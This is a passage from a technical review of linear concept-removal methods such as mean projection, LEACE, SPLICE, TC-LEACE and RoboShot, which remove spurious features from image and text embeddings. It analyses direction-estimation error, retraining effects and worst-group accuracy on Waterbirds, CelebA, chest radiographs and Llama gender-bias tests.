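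JSE needs both labels for each example, as group balancing does, and depends on the rare groups. When few examples have conflicting labels, many pairs of perpendicular vectors fit the data almost equally well, and the pair JSE chooses may not match the true directions. At 95% agreement between the labels on Waterbirds and CelebA, methods that retrain the last layer with more weight on rare or misclassified examples did better than JSE. The researchers attribute this result to sampling noise in the directions JSE estimates.

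## Choosing the removal method and whether to retrain the classifier

After removing an estimated direction, an engineer can leave the classifier's last layer unchanged, as RoboShot does, or fit a new one to the edited embeddings, as in the Waterbirds tests of JSE and LEACE. The same error in the direction can have very different effects in the two cases. The sin²θ rule, which gives the spurious weight left after a purely benign error, applies only when the last layer is left unchanged.

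### What a retrained head can still use

Before removal, the average water image and the average land image differ by 2s along the spurious direction. Removal subtracts the part of this difference that lies along the estimated direction, which has length 2s cos θ. This leaves a length of 2s sin θ, so the edited data keep a fraction sin θ of the background difference. With three concepts and a noise of 0.2, the angle error θ is about 16 degrees. The frozen head then keeps 7% of its spurious weight, but the data keep 27% of the difference.

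The two fractions differ because of where the leftover difference points. It lies along

sin θ · (spurious direction) − cos θ · u

where u is the benign direction of the error. At small angles this is almost entirely benign, and the frozen head has no weight there. A new classifier can put weight on it. Suppose the two backgrounds are four standard deviations of the noise apart, as at strength 1. A new classifier that looks for water after the removal can then reach an AUROC of about 0.78. (Before removal it would be 0.998, and chance is 0.5.)

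Whether a retrained bird classifier uses what remains of the background feature depends on its training data. If all four combinations of bird and background are equally common, the background does not help predict the bird, so the new head ignores it and reaches 97.7% accuracy on every combination. But a head trained on such data would reach 97.7% without any removal.

If the training data have almost no conflicting examples, the retrained head uses whatever background signal is left. With equal noise on every axis, its weights are proportional to the difference between the class means in the edited data. At h = s = 1, these are the same weights the frozen head has after removal, so worst-group accuracy at 30 degrees is 91.0% with or without retraining. Retraining lowers this accuracy from 86.8% to 75.8% when the background signal is stronger (s = 1.5) and raises it from 94.1% to 96.6% when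 the signal is weaker (s = 0.5).

Retraining does the most damage when the leftover difference lies along an axis with little noise. Suppose the angle error is 16 degrees, h = s = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 along u and 0.5 along the other axes. The frozen head classifies 96.7% of the conflicting examples correctly. A head retrained without conflicting examples classifies only about 69% correctly, because the small background difference is easy to detect and the new head gives it a large weight. Sampling error rarely causes this, since a difference of means has little error on axes with little noise, but the error of a direction from text prompts need not be small on those axes.

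### A fresh classifier after a noisy removal

A simulation in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* shows how much of a concept a new classifier can recover after the concept's estimated direction is removed. The researchers drew points with 1,024 independent normal coordinates and labelled each point by the sign of the first coordinate, so the concept has a single known direction. They estimated that direction as a difference of group means and projected it out of the data. They then trained a new logistic regression on 2,000 other edited points and tested it on 2,000 more. The table adds the angle error, calculated from the sample-size formula.

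| Points used to estimate the direction | Angle error (calculated) | AUROC of the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76° | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 52° | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 42° | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 32° | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 24° | 0.572 |
| Exact direction | 0° | 0.499 |

These values understate what remains in the data because 2,000 points are few for a classifier with 1,024 weights. We calculate that a classifier that used the leftover difference perfectly would reach about 0.87 after a removal based on 1,000 points and about 0.69 after a removal based on 8,000.

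The same decline appeared in features from a video network, where the concept was whether a hand is touching an object. After LEACE, a new classifier's AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.647 on one dataset as the estimation sample grew from 100 to 6,000 images. On another dataset, it fell from 0.927 to 0.626 as the sample grew from 100 to 4,000. Nobody knows the exact concept direction in these features, so part of the classifier's remaining performance may come from real contact information in other directions.

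### How the removal methods differ

Plain projection works with any estimated direction, including one from text prompts, which needs no labelled images. In mean projection, the direction is the difference between the average embeddings of the two backgrounds, and removing it makes those averages equal in the data used to fit it. No linear classifier can then predict the background in those data better than a constant guess, as measured by a convex loss such as the logistic loss. This property is called linear guardedness.

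LEACE and SPLICE (which some papers spell SPLINCE) also give this guarantee. If the concept and the task each have two values, mean projection, LEACE and SPLICE can all be written in the same form:

x − [g·(x − μ) / (g·δ)] δ

Here δ is the difference between the two background means, μ is the average embedding, and the weights g measure how much "water" an embedding contains. All three methods subtract a multiple of δ. They differ only in g:

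- Mean projection uses g = δ.
- LEACE uses g = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. These are the weights of a least-squares probe for the background. Of all affine maps that equalise the two means, this one changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance.
- SPLICE uses g = Σ⁻¹(δ − cτ), where τ is the difference between the average waterbird and the average landbird. It chooses the number c so that g·τ = 0, which leaves the difference τ unchanged by the edit.

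INLP does not fit this form because it projects out the weights of one probe after another. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* introduces TC-LEACE, which computes one background difference among waterbirds and another among landbirds, then removes both in whitened coordinates. It applies the same map to every image, so new images need no labels.

| Method | Labels needed to fit it | Behaviour with noisy or correlated data |
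|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | Background | Tilts towards the bird if the labels are correlated |
| INLP | Background | Every round can add a new error and remove another direction |
| LEACE | Background | Same tilt as mean projection, plus error in the covariance |
| SPLICE | Background and bird | Removes the same tilted δ but keeps the average difference between the birds |
| TC-LEACE | Background and bird for every image | No tilt, but the error depends on the rarest groups |

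LEACE and mean projection are the same map when the noise within each background is equal in all directions, so LEACE has no advantage in that case. When the noise is unequal, LEACE changes the embeddings less, but it requires an estimate of Σ, which has about 295,000 distinct entries in 768 dimensions. In the hand-contact features, the researchers removed one probe direction in coordinates whitened with an estimated covariance. The AUROC afterwards was 0.838 when they estimated the covariance from 200 images and 0.639 when they used 17,206.

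The number of rounds INLP needs can depend on how the representation mixes the concept with unrelated noise. Suppose one axis contains S + N and another contains N, where the sign of S indicates the background and N is unrelated noise. A least-squares probe subtracts the second axis from the first, which recovers S exactly. Projecting out the probe's weight direction leaves the sum of the two axes, S + 2N, which still contains S. INLP therefore needs a second round, which removes everything left in the two axes. The difference of means points along the first axis alone, since N averages zero on both backgrounds. Projecting it out leaves only N.

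*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* proves this result for any nonzero amount of mixing and also tests a similar procedure on finite samples. The concept was an angle, given by its sine and cosine, and each round removed both directions of a two-output probe. With 4,000 examples and no mixing, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With equal mixing and a cap of eight rounds, it always needed at least two rounds and averaged 5.75, although one round could in principle have removed the whole concept.

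### When the choice of method changes predictions

Retraining can make the choice between mean projection, LEACE and SPLICE irrelevant. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, which introduced SPLICE, proves that projections which delete the same directions lead to the same predictions once a linear classifier is refitted without regularisation, provided the loss has a unique minimum. An invertible linear map turns one set of edited embeddings into the other, so the new weights can compensate for the difference. All three methods delete only δ, so a tilt in δ harms a retrained linear classifier equally under each. On chest radiographs, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* found that SPLICE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC for retrained linear classifiers.

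The choice of removal method does matter for a frozen head. In the earlier two-axis case with 95% agreement and s = 0.5, plain projection inverts the head and leaves 3.3% accuracy on the conflicting groups. SPLICE prevents the inversion because it preserves the difference between the head's average scores for the two birds. But the tilt of 1.8 still gives the background a weight of −1.8 relative to the bird, so accuracy is 96.7% on the conflicting groups and 53.9% on the aligned ones. Without any removal, worst-group accuracy would be 76.0%.

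The SPLICE researchers tested a frozen head on three Llama language models. They wanted to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual score, and the researchers measured how much one unit of each score multiplied the odds that the model continues with "he" and not "she". For stereotypes, the factor was between 3.6 and 4.0 before removal and between 0.79 and 0.88 afterwards with every method. The factors for factual gender differed much more:

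| Model | No removal | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SAL reduces to mean projection when the concept has two values. SPLICE kept the most factual influence in all three models, but that influence still changed, rising by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and falling by almost a third in Llama 3. Preserving the covariance between the embeddings and the factual score does not preserve what a frozen head computes from the embeddings.

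Regularisation also makes the methods differ. In two further experiments, the researchers retrained the last layer with a penalty on large weights. They varied the correlation between the task and the concept in the training data and kept the two uncorrelated in the test data. The classifier identified professors from short biographies after the removal of information about gender in one experiment, and toxic comments after the removal of information about their language in the other. As the training correlation grew, SPLICE outperformed LEACE and SAL in both average and worst-group accuracy.

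The equivalence theorem implies that this advantage comes from the penalty. LEACE and SAL probably shrink the task difference when it overlaps with the concept, so the new head needs large weights to use what is left, and the penalty discourages large weights. SPLICE keeps the difference at full size. The researchers say they have no theory of when SPLICE should do better, and that SPLICE can distort embeddings, sometimes enough to fail in a network's middle layers.

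### Why removal across all images conflicts with removal within classes

Mean projection, LEACE and SPLICE equalise the average water image and the average land image across the whole dataset. For worst-group accuracy, however, waterbirds should get the same scores on water as on land, and so should landbirds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that if bird and background are correlated, a linear removal cannot equalise both the dataset-wide averages and the scores within each bird class without destroying all linear information about the bird.

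The proof is short. Suppose a removal has equalised the backgrounds within each class. Every linear score then has one average for waterbirds, m₁, and one for landbirds, m₀, whatever the background. A share P(waterbird | water) of the water images show waterbirds, so their average score is

m₀ + P(waterbird | water) · (m₁ − m₀)

and the same expression with P(waterbird | land) gives the average for land. The two averages differ by β(m₁ − m₀), where β is again the difference between the two shares. Removal across the whole dataset requires this to be zero. If β is not zero, m₁ must equal m₀ for every linear score, so no linear score separates the average waterbird from the average landbird.

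This applies even with unlimited data and a perfectly executed removal. It also applies to SPLICE, which equalises the backgrounds across the dataset and keeps the difference between the birds, so it must leave a background difference within at least one class. In the two-axis model, this difference is the −εq term that correlated labels leave in the score. TC-LEACE instead equalises the backgrounds within each class of the fitting data, but not across the dataset.

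The researchers compared LEACE and TC-LEACE on their 19,237 chest radiographs. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to remove was the chest tube often used to treat it. Here β is about 0.77. They edited embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image network trained on chest radiographs, and then trained new classifiers. All values in the table are AUROCs on patients not used for fitting.

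| Test | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Same, comparing only images without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Same, collapsed lungs with a tube against images with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, when the diagnosis is known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

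Before removal, the linear classifier found collapsed lungs more easily when a tube was present, which suggests that it used the tube as a cue. After LEACE, it found them much less easily with a tube than without one, which is the overcorrection that the two-axis model predicts for a positive tilt. TC-LEACE roughly halved the original advantage with a tube, from 0.063 to 0.033, without reversing it.

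The tube was still detectable after either method. The last row shows how well the stronger of a logistic regression and a small neural network detected it among patients with the same diagnosis. For logistic regression alone, the AUROC was 0.606 after LEACE and 0.624 after TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE's slightly higher value came from patients without a collapsed lung, for whom it had only about 100 images with a tube.

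A test on the CelebA photographs covered 85 pairs of attributes and four image networks. The researchers measured the part of the loss in task AUROC that came from comparing images with different values of the removed attribute. For a linear classifier, this loss was 0.011 to 0.014 after LEACE and 0.004 to 0.007 after TC-LEACE. Most of the benefit came from the third of pairs with the strongest correlation, where TC-LEACE cut this loss by about two thirds. In the third with the weakest correlation, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions where LEACE removes one. Averaged over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

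The study is about privacy and reports AUROC rather than worst-group accuracy, but its results support within-class removal when the correlation is strong and every group has enough examples.

### Removing more than the full component

With a frozen head, the engineer can also choose how much to subtract. Let λ be the removal strength, so that the edit is

x − λ (x·v / v·v) v

and λ = 1 is ordinary removal. After a purely benign error, ordinary removal takes away only a fraction cos²θ of the spurious weight. With strength λ, the weight left over is b(1 − λ cos²θ), where b is the original weight. Setting λ = 1/cos²θ makes it zero.

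The stronger edit also adds noise, because it increases the magnitude of the head's weight on the benign direction from b sin θ cos θ to b tan θ. With equal head weights and both features at strength 1, worst-group accuracy becomes Φ(cos θ/σ). The table uses σ = 0.5.

| Angle error | λ = 1/cos²θ | Accuracy at λ = 1 | Accuracy at λ = 1/cos²θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.07 | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| 30° | 1.33 | 91.0% | 95.8% |
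| 45° | 2 | 79.3% | 92.1% |
| 60° | 4 | 64.7% | 84.1% |

No other strength gives a higher worst-group accuracy in this case, though this result is derived from the model, not from experiments. The formula requires an estimate of θ, which can be obtained by comparing the directions estimated from two half-samples. If the cosine between these directions is c, the formula becomes λ = (1 + c)/(2c). In the example with 1,000 images, the cosine of 0.39 gives a strength of about 1.8.

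Setting the removal strength λ too high reverses the sign of the spurious weight and adds more noise. With an angle error of 45 degrees, setting λ to 3 instead of 2 gives a worst-group accuracy of 70.4%, which is lower than with ordinary removal.

A tilt towards the bird can also make the stronger edit harmful. Suppose correlated labels give the direction a tilt of 0.5, and sampling noise adds a benign error equal in length to the spurious component. Comparing half-samples detects the noise but not the tilt, and gives a strength of 1.8. Worst-group accuracy is then 62.3%, compared with 74.8% for ordinary removal, because the stronger edit also subtracts more of the bird. The correction is safe only when the labels are balanced or the engineer has measured the tilt separately.

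The correction does not work if the head is retrained. Ordinary removal (λ = 1) deletes the component along v, but any other strength λ only multiplies it by 1 − λ. At λ = 2, for example, the component changes sign and keeps its size. A head retrained without regularisation can undo this scaling and make the same predictions as it would have without the edit.

### When an exact removal lowers accuracy

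Retraining can lower accuracy even if the removal is exact and takes away only the spurious feature. Khani and Liang (2020) show this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do.

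In the paper's simplest example, two helpful features determine the target, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s fits equally well and has a smaller sum of squares (2 instead of 4). This model predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The true weight on z₂ is 2, and any α between 0 and 4 is closer to 2 than the weight of 0 learned without s, so removing s increases the error.

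The general condition has the same form. Let T be the part of the target that comes from directions absent from the training data, S the part of the spurious feature that comes from those directions, and w the model's weight on the spurious feature. The model without the feature misses T entirely, while the model with it misses T − wS. Removal therefore increases the average squared error exactly when

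w² E[S²] < 2w E[ST]

where E is the average over the test group. The answer can differ between groups, because it depends on how much each group varies in the unseen directions. Khani and Liang also prove that making the target and the spurious feature independent in the training and test data does not guarantee that removal helps.

A head fitted to 300 edited embeddings of 512 entries each is in this regime, but a frozen head is not, because nothing is refitted. More training data reduces the effect because it leaves fewer directions unseen. In the paper's experiments on pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew.

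Removing one spurious feature can also increase the weight on another. In an example with two spurious features, dropping one raises the other's weight from 2/3 to 1. Khani and Liang saw a similar effect in CelebA with a model that detected lipstick and received hair colour and earrings as extra inputs. Dropping hair colour lowered accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%.

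In the main CelebA experiment, the researchers trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled photographs, both with and without a single extra input, earrings.

| Group | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
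| Both | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, but the worst group gained almost 26. Khani and Liang's result is therefore mainly a warning about average accuracy and about groups that benefit from the spurious feature. For worst-group accuracy, removal was clearly worthwhile here. (The photographs still showed the earrings, so this experiment removed an input and not all information about it.)

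The proposed remedy for the lost accuracy is self-training. A model that uses the spurious feature labels a large set of unlabelled examples, and a second model that never receives the feature trains on these labels together with the original ones. In the linear case, with enough unlabelled examples, the second model learns how the helpful features determine the spurious one. Its predictions then match the first model's exactly, but changing the spurious feature alone does not affect them.

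A second model trained to match the first model's predictions also copies its errors, which is a risk for the worst group. On CelebA, the second model recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the worst group's gain. But it lost most of that gain on the handwritten digits, where the spurious feature was the label of a second digit beside the first. Removing that feature raised accuracy on pairs with different digits from 53.4% to 64.1%, and self-training lowered it to 56.7%.

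## What the small model predicts correctly about real networks

The experiments in the RoboShot paper come closest to the setting of the three-feature model, because the directions come from text prompts, the head stays frozen, and Adila and colleagues measured removal separately from boosting. The results date from 2023, and most of the networks are older. The networks are a small and a large version of CLIP (ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14) and two others of the same kind, ALIGN and AltCLIP.

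Two of the datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, have a single spurious feature with two values, as the model assumes. The other two, PACS and VLCS, match the model's assumptions less closely. PACS contains seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches), and VLCS contains photographs of five kinds of object from four collections. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after removal, without boosting.

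| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ALIGN | AltCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9% → 50.4% | 27.3% → 35.8% | 50.3% → 41.6% | 35.8% → 59.0% |
| CelebA | 72.7% → 81.5% | 74.3% → 82.8% | 77.2% → 78.0% | 79.7% → 75.6% |
| PACS | 82.1% → 83.7% | 79.8% → 79.8% | 77.1% → 78.0% | 82.6% → 83.0% |
| VLCS | 20.5% → 22.7% | 4.2% → 6.8% | 33.0% → 30.7% | 24.7% → 24.4% |

Removal raised worst-group accuracy in 11 of the 16 cases, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The large gains were on Waterbirds and CelebA. On PACS and VLCS, no change reached 3 points. A likely reason is that sketches or badly framed photographs are harder to recognise in themselves, and projecting out a direction recovers only accuracy lost to a spurious feature.

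The losses fit the model's prediction that a classifier which relies less on the spurious feature needs a more exact direction. On each of the three datasets where removal did harm, the network with the highest initial worst-group accuracy lost the most. That network was ALIGN on Waterbirds and VLCS, and AltCLIP on CelebA. A high starting accuracy would not by itself cause a loss, though it does leave less room for improvement.

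A fifth dataset, of chest radiographs, is a poor test, although a medical version of CLIP improved on it from 28.9% to 41.8%. The groups that Adila and colleagues list for this dataset are the two diagnoses themselves, collapsed lung and no collapsed lung, so there is no conflicting group. Shifting the decision threshold towards the neglected diagnosis could produce the same gain.

### Conflicting images gain what aligned images lose

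In whole datasets, as in the landbird example, removal helps conflicting images but hurts aligned ones. Adila and colleagues showed this on Waterbirds and CelebA by plotting how each step of RoboShot changed each image's margin, which is its inner product with the correct class embedding minus its inner product with the wrong one. Boosting did little on Waterbirds but raised the margins of both kinds of image on CelebA, where the classes differ in hair colour, a visible feature that a language model can easily describe.

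This is good evidence for the direction of the effect. Its size is harder to check because the published averages are ambiguous. On Waterbirds, removal lowered average accuracy from 88.7% to 82.7% for the larger CLIP and from 90.1% to 81.4% for AltCLIP, while worst-group accuracy rose in both. This combination cannot occur in the two-axis model if aligned and conflicting images count equally. Any removal that shrinks the background's weight relative to the bird's then raises the average, because the conflicting groups gain more accuracy than the aligned ones lose.

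Removing the spurious feature can lower average accuracy if the average weights the groups as in the Waterbirds training set, where the background matches the bird in 95% of images. Even then, exact removal would lower accuracy by at most a point or two, so a fall of 6 to 9 points suggests overcorrection, which a positive tilt causes. A "water" direction would have a positive tilt if it contained some of the waterbird direction, and captions that mention water and waterbirds together could easily cause this.

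It is unclear how Adila and colleagues weighted the groups when averaging accuracy. For the full RoboShot method on Waterbirds, they report average accuracies of 82.0% and 79.9% for the two CLIP models. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same worst-group accuracies as they do (54.4% and 45.2%) but averages of 71.9% and 64.4%. This suggests that the two papers weight the groups differently, which would mean their average accuracies are not comparable.

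### When the two directions overlap

Removal failed most clearly for ALIGN on Waterbirds, where it lowered worst-group accuracy and reduced average accuracy from 72.0% to 56.4%. Adila and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that ALIGN's text vectors for spurious descriptions were indistinguishable from those for helpful ones. After the edit, ALIGN's image embeddings bunched together within the region they had originally occupied, whereas CLIP's moved well away from their old positions.

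This resembles the two-axis model at a tilt of 1, where the estimated direction is parallel to the head's weights and removal sets every score to zero. Accuracy then approaches chance in all groups. ALIGN's average accuracy was 50.9% with both removal and boosting.

The margin analysis adds a detail. Adila and colleagues write that removal improved performance on conflicting images even for ALIGN. If so, the worst group after removal was probably an aligned one, which again points to a positive tilt. (The other possibility is that one conflicting group improved while the other declined.)

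The model does not explain why boosting alone raised ALIGN's worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 56.4%. If the helpful vector were parallel to the head's weights, boosting it would double every score and change no prediction. So the overlap between the two kinds of vector must be incomplete, or the other dimensions of the embedding must matter.

Another run comes close to showing the inversion that the model predicts for large positive tilts. RoboShot normally makes its vectors perpendicular to each other before using them. When Adila and colleagues skipped this step and applied both removal and boosting, ALIGN's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 36.5% and its average was 38.2%. Because the average was only 1.7 points above the worst group, accuracy must have been below 50% for both waterbirds and landbirds under any of the usual weightings, so reversing every answer would have improved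 accuracy on both. This is a single run, and boosting contributed to the result, but random guessing or a shifted threshold would not produce this pattern.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, reran the full method on ALIGN and also saw it fail, with a drop from 50.0% to 38.3% on Waterbirds. They also tested a CLIP model built on a ResNet-50, which Adila and colleagues had not included, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 41.0% to 27.6%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 32.8% on COVID-19 radiographs and from 18.1% to 10.9% on satellite images with 62 classes. An engineer who uses concept directions from a language model without checking them therefore risks lowering worst-group accuracy.

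### Better descriptions, larger gains

If error in the direction limits the gain, a cleaner direction should produce a larger gain with the same network and head. The experiment with averaged embeddings supports this. On Waterbirds, the gain was 1.9 points using the words "land" and "water" alone and 25.5 points using averages over lists of related concepts.

To find out whether averaging isolates a concept, Adila and colleagues collected 100 web images for each of five concepts and discarded the unsuitable ones by eye. They then compared the images with the plain text embedding and with the averaged one. The mean cosine rose in all five cases, but only slightly. The largest rise was for "blue", from 0.213 to 0.229. For "yellow" and "square" the cosine rose by 0.009 and 0.006, and for "green" and "red" by only 0.004.

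These cosines are a weak proxy for the angle error. If they rose only because the text vector came closer to the true concept direction, the share of the spurious weight removed, cos²θ, would rise by 3% to 16% of its former value, far too little to turn a gain of 1.9 points into one of 25.5. The difference between two text embeddings cancels what they share, but each cosine includes it, so the difference can change a lot while the cosines change little. The five concepts are also colours and a shape rather than backgrounds.

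A second test is to change the language model that writes the descriptions, which was ChatGPT in all the results so far. Adila and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller CLIP with three weaker language models, this time using removal and boosting together. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Source of the descriptions | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 27.9% | 72.7% | 82.1% | 20.5% |
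| ChatGPT | 54.4% | 80.5% | 86.3% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 39.9% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 26.1% |
| LLaMA | 36.5% | 82.0% | 71.9% | 18.2% |
| Flan-T5 | 32.4% | 68.2% | 80.3% | 20.5% |

ChatGPT's descriptions improved performance by 12.8 points on average over the four datasets, while those of the other three models changed it by between −0.5 and 2.7 points. With these weaker models, RoboShot beat the unedited classifier in only six of the 12 cases, and on PACS it did worse with all three. These results only partly support the paper's claim that RoboShot still beats the unedited classifier when the language model is weaker. The ranking of the models fits the prediction, but the researchers had to word the questions differently for each kind of model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of answer quality.

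Worst-group and average accuracy also rose almost linearly with the number of descriptions the method used. One would expect this if the background occupies several directions and each description covers part of it, as in the simulation with 12 spurious concepts.

Experiments on text classifiers allow a rough comparison between directions from labels and directions from a language model. In these experiments, Adila and colleagues used only removal, with embeddings from BERT and Ada. For two datasets of toxic comments, CivilComments and HateXplain, they built the directions from the datasets' own annotations of which social groups a comment mentions. Worst-group accuracy rose by 9.0 and 1.7 points on CivilComments and by 14.0 and 6.8 points on HateXplain. For Amazon reviews, where the directions came from ChatGPT, it rose by 0.2 and 0.4 points. The comparison is suggestive at most, because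 the datasets differ in much more than the source of the direction and the smallest group in HateXplain has six comments.

Optimising the edit does little to make up for a poorly estimated direction, at least on Waterbirds. In a variant of RoboShot, a training step adjusts the whole projection so that images have small inner products with the spurious vectors and large ones with the helpful vectors. It uses the estimated vectors unchanged, so it cannot correct errors in them. The variant needs no training labels, but it uses labelled validation images to choose the final version. On the smaller CLIP, it raised worst-group accuracy by 4.6 points on PACS and 11.5 on VLCS, but only from 54.5% to 55.2% on Waterbirds.

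### Assumptions that real embeddings break

The model gives each concept its own axis, perpendicular to the others. Adila and colleagues tested a related property, whether the estimated vectors are perpendicular, by skipping the step that makes them so. If the vectors were already perpendicular, skipping it would change nothing. For removal alone, it changed worst-group accuracy by less than 3 points in most cases, and the researchers concluded that the language model's answers are almost perpendicular when there are two classes. But on Waterbirds, skipping the step raised the smaller CLIP's accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3% and lowered ALIGN's from 41.6% to 36.6%, so the vectors there overlap enough to affect accuracy.

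Boosting is much more sensitive to overlap than removal is. Each boost doubles the component along its vector, so ten nearly identical vectors multiply that component by about 1,000. In PACS and VLCS, RoboShot forms a vector for every pair of classes, and many of these vectors are similar. Without the step, boosting alone reduced the smaller CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 82.1% to 37.8% on PACS and to zero on VLCS. Repeated removal doesn't cause this problem, because once a component is gone there is nothing left to subtract.

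**A correct threshold.** In the three-feature model, the benign axis cancels and the threshold between the classes is right from the start. A zero-shot classifier's threshold can be wrong, because one class name may score higher on every input. Adila and colleagues combined removal with an existing calibration method for text classifiers that corrects for such class names. When they used Ada embeddings to classify texts as being about a man or a woman, accuracy on the worse class was 60.0% with no edit, 60.1% after removal, 77.8% after calibration and 77.9% after both. The groups are again the classes here, so removal had no conflicting group to help, and the whole problem was the threshold.

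Calibration can lower worst-group accuracy. On CivilComments with Ada, calibration reduced it from 43.2% to 31.2%, while removal raised it to 44.9%. Some of the accuracy missing from real worst groups is unrelated to the spurious weight, and the formulas for the gain do not account for it.

The accuracy formulas also assume that every group has the same noise. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues build on earlier findings that CLIP's image embeddings form an elongated shell, with common combinations near the centre and rare ones further out in sparser regions. For the larger CLIP on Waterbirds, they measured how far the text "a photo of a waterbird" lies from each group of images, in units of that group's own spread. Landbirds over water were closer to the text than waterbirds over land.

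This is the same error as in the landbird example, but it now depends on a group's spread as well as its mean. With a fixed decision boundary, a wider spread moves a group's accuracy towards 50%, whether it starts above or below. A single σ for all groups would then underestimate accuracy for some groups and overestimate it for others. The two-axis formulas also work with a separate σ for each group, but those values have to be measured.

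### Shifting and rescaling instead of projecting

Newer zero-shot methods avoid projection. Lu and colleagues proposed one of them, TIE, in the paper whose accuracy formula we corrected earlier. TIE moves each image embedding a set distance along a direction taken from text about the image's background. It moves images with water backgrounds away from "water" and those with land backgrounds away from "land". TIE requires the background of every test image, but a variant, TIE*, estimates it by comparing the image with the two background descriptions.

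In the two-axis model, suppose the background is known and the shift distance is calibrated so that each kind of bird gets the same average score over water and over land. If both features have strength 1, every group then has an accuracy of Φ(1/(σ√2)), or 92.1%. This is lower than the 97.7% from exact removal, because a shift leaves the noise on the background axis in place. But it does not depend on the tilt of the estimated direction, since a longer or shorter shift can make up for a direction that is partly wrong. A calibrated shift therefore beats projection once the tilt exceeds 0.27 in size, or 15 degrees.

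The calibration needs data, a requirement that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues name as a weakness of such methods. If the guess about the background is wrong, a conflicting image moves the wrong way and ends up with twice the original background signal against it, which lowers its chance of a correct prediction to 7.9%. If one guess in ten is wrong, accuracy on the conflicting groups drops from 92.1% to 83.7%.

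Density-Aware Translation (DAT), the method of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, leaves the embeddings where they are and changes the similarity scores. It works in four steps:

1. Collect a small reference set of images for each combination of class and background, 56 per group on Waterbirds.
2. Compare the test image with a text for each combination, such as a waterbird with a land background.
3. Measure how isolated the test image is from each reference set, as the ratio of its distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour there to the same distance for those neighbours themselves.
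4. Divide each similarity by this ratio raised to a power λ, and choose the class with the highest result. (An average over the backgrounds also competes for the highest score.)

A variant, DAT*, predicts the backgrounds of the reference images instead of using background labels. The next table gives Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. It includes Orth-Cali, an older method that projects named spurious directions out of the text embeddings. Projecting the class embeddings has the same effect as projecting the images, by the argument used for the frozen head.

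| Method | Information about the background | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 41.4% | 31.9% |
| RoboShot | A language model's guesses | 54.4% | 45.2% |
| Orth-Cali | Names of the backgrounds | 55.0% | 58.9% |
| TIE* | Names of the backgrounds | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| TIE | Label for every test image | 71.4% | 78.8% |
| DAT* | Names, plus reference images | 64.0% | 79.8% |
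| DAT | Labelled reference images | 75.1% | 83.3% |

Methods that receive more information about the background are generally more accurate. RoboShot receives the least and gains the least, so the table compares the information each method receives as much as it compares projection with its alternatives. The drop from TIE to TIE* is 10 points for the smaller CLIP and 17 for the larger one. In the two-axis model, guessing 12% and 20% of the backgrounds wrong would cause drops of these sizes.

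DAT is called a zero-shot method because it involves no training, but on Waterbirds it uses 224 labelled images, including every waterbird over land in the training set. These images probably affect its predictions more than the text does. At the Waterbirds setting of λ = 10, if an image is 10% more isolated from one group's reference set than from another's, its score for the first group is divided by a further 2.6. Similarities between CLIP images and texts vary much less (the cosines in the test of averaged embeddings ranged from 0.21 to 0.25), so at this setting DAT behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier on labelled groups.

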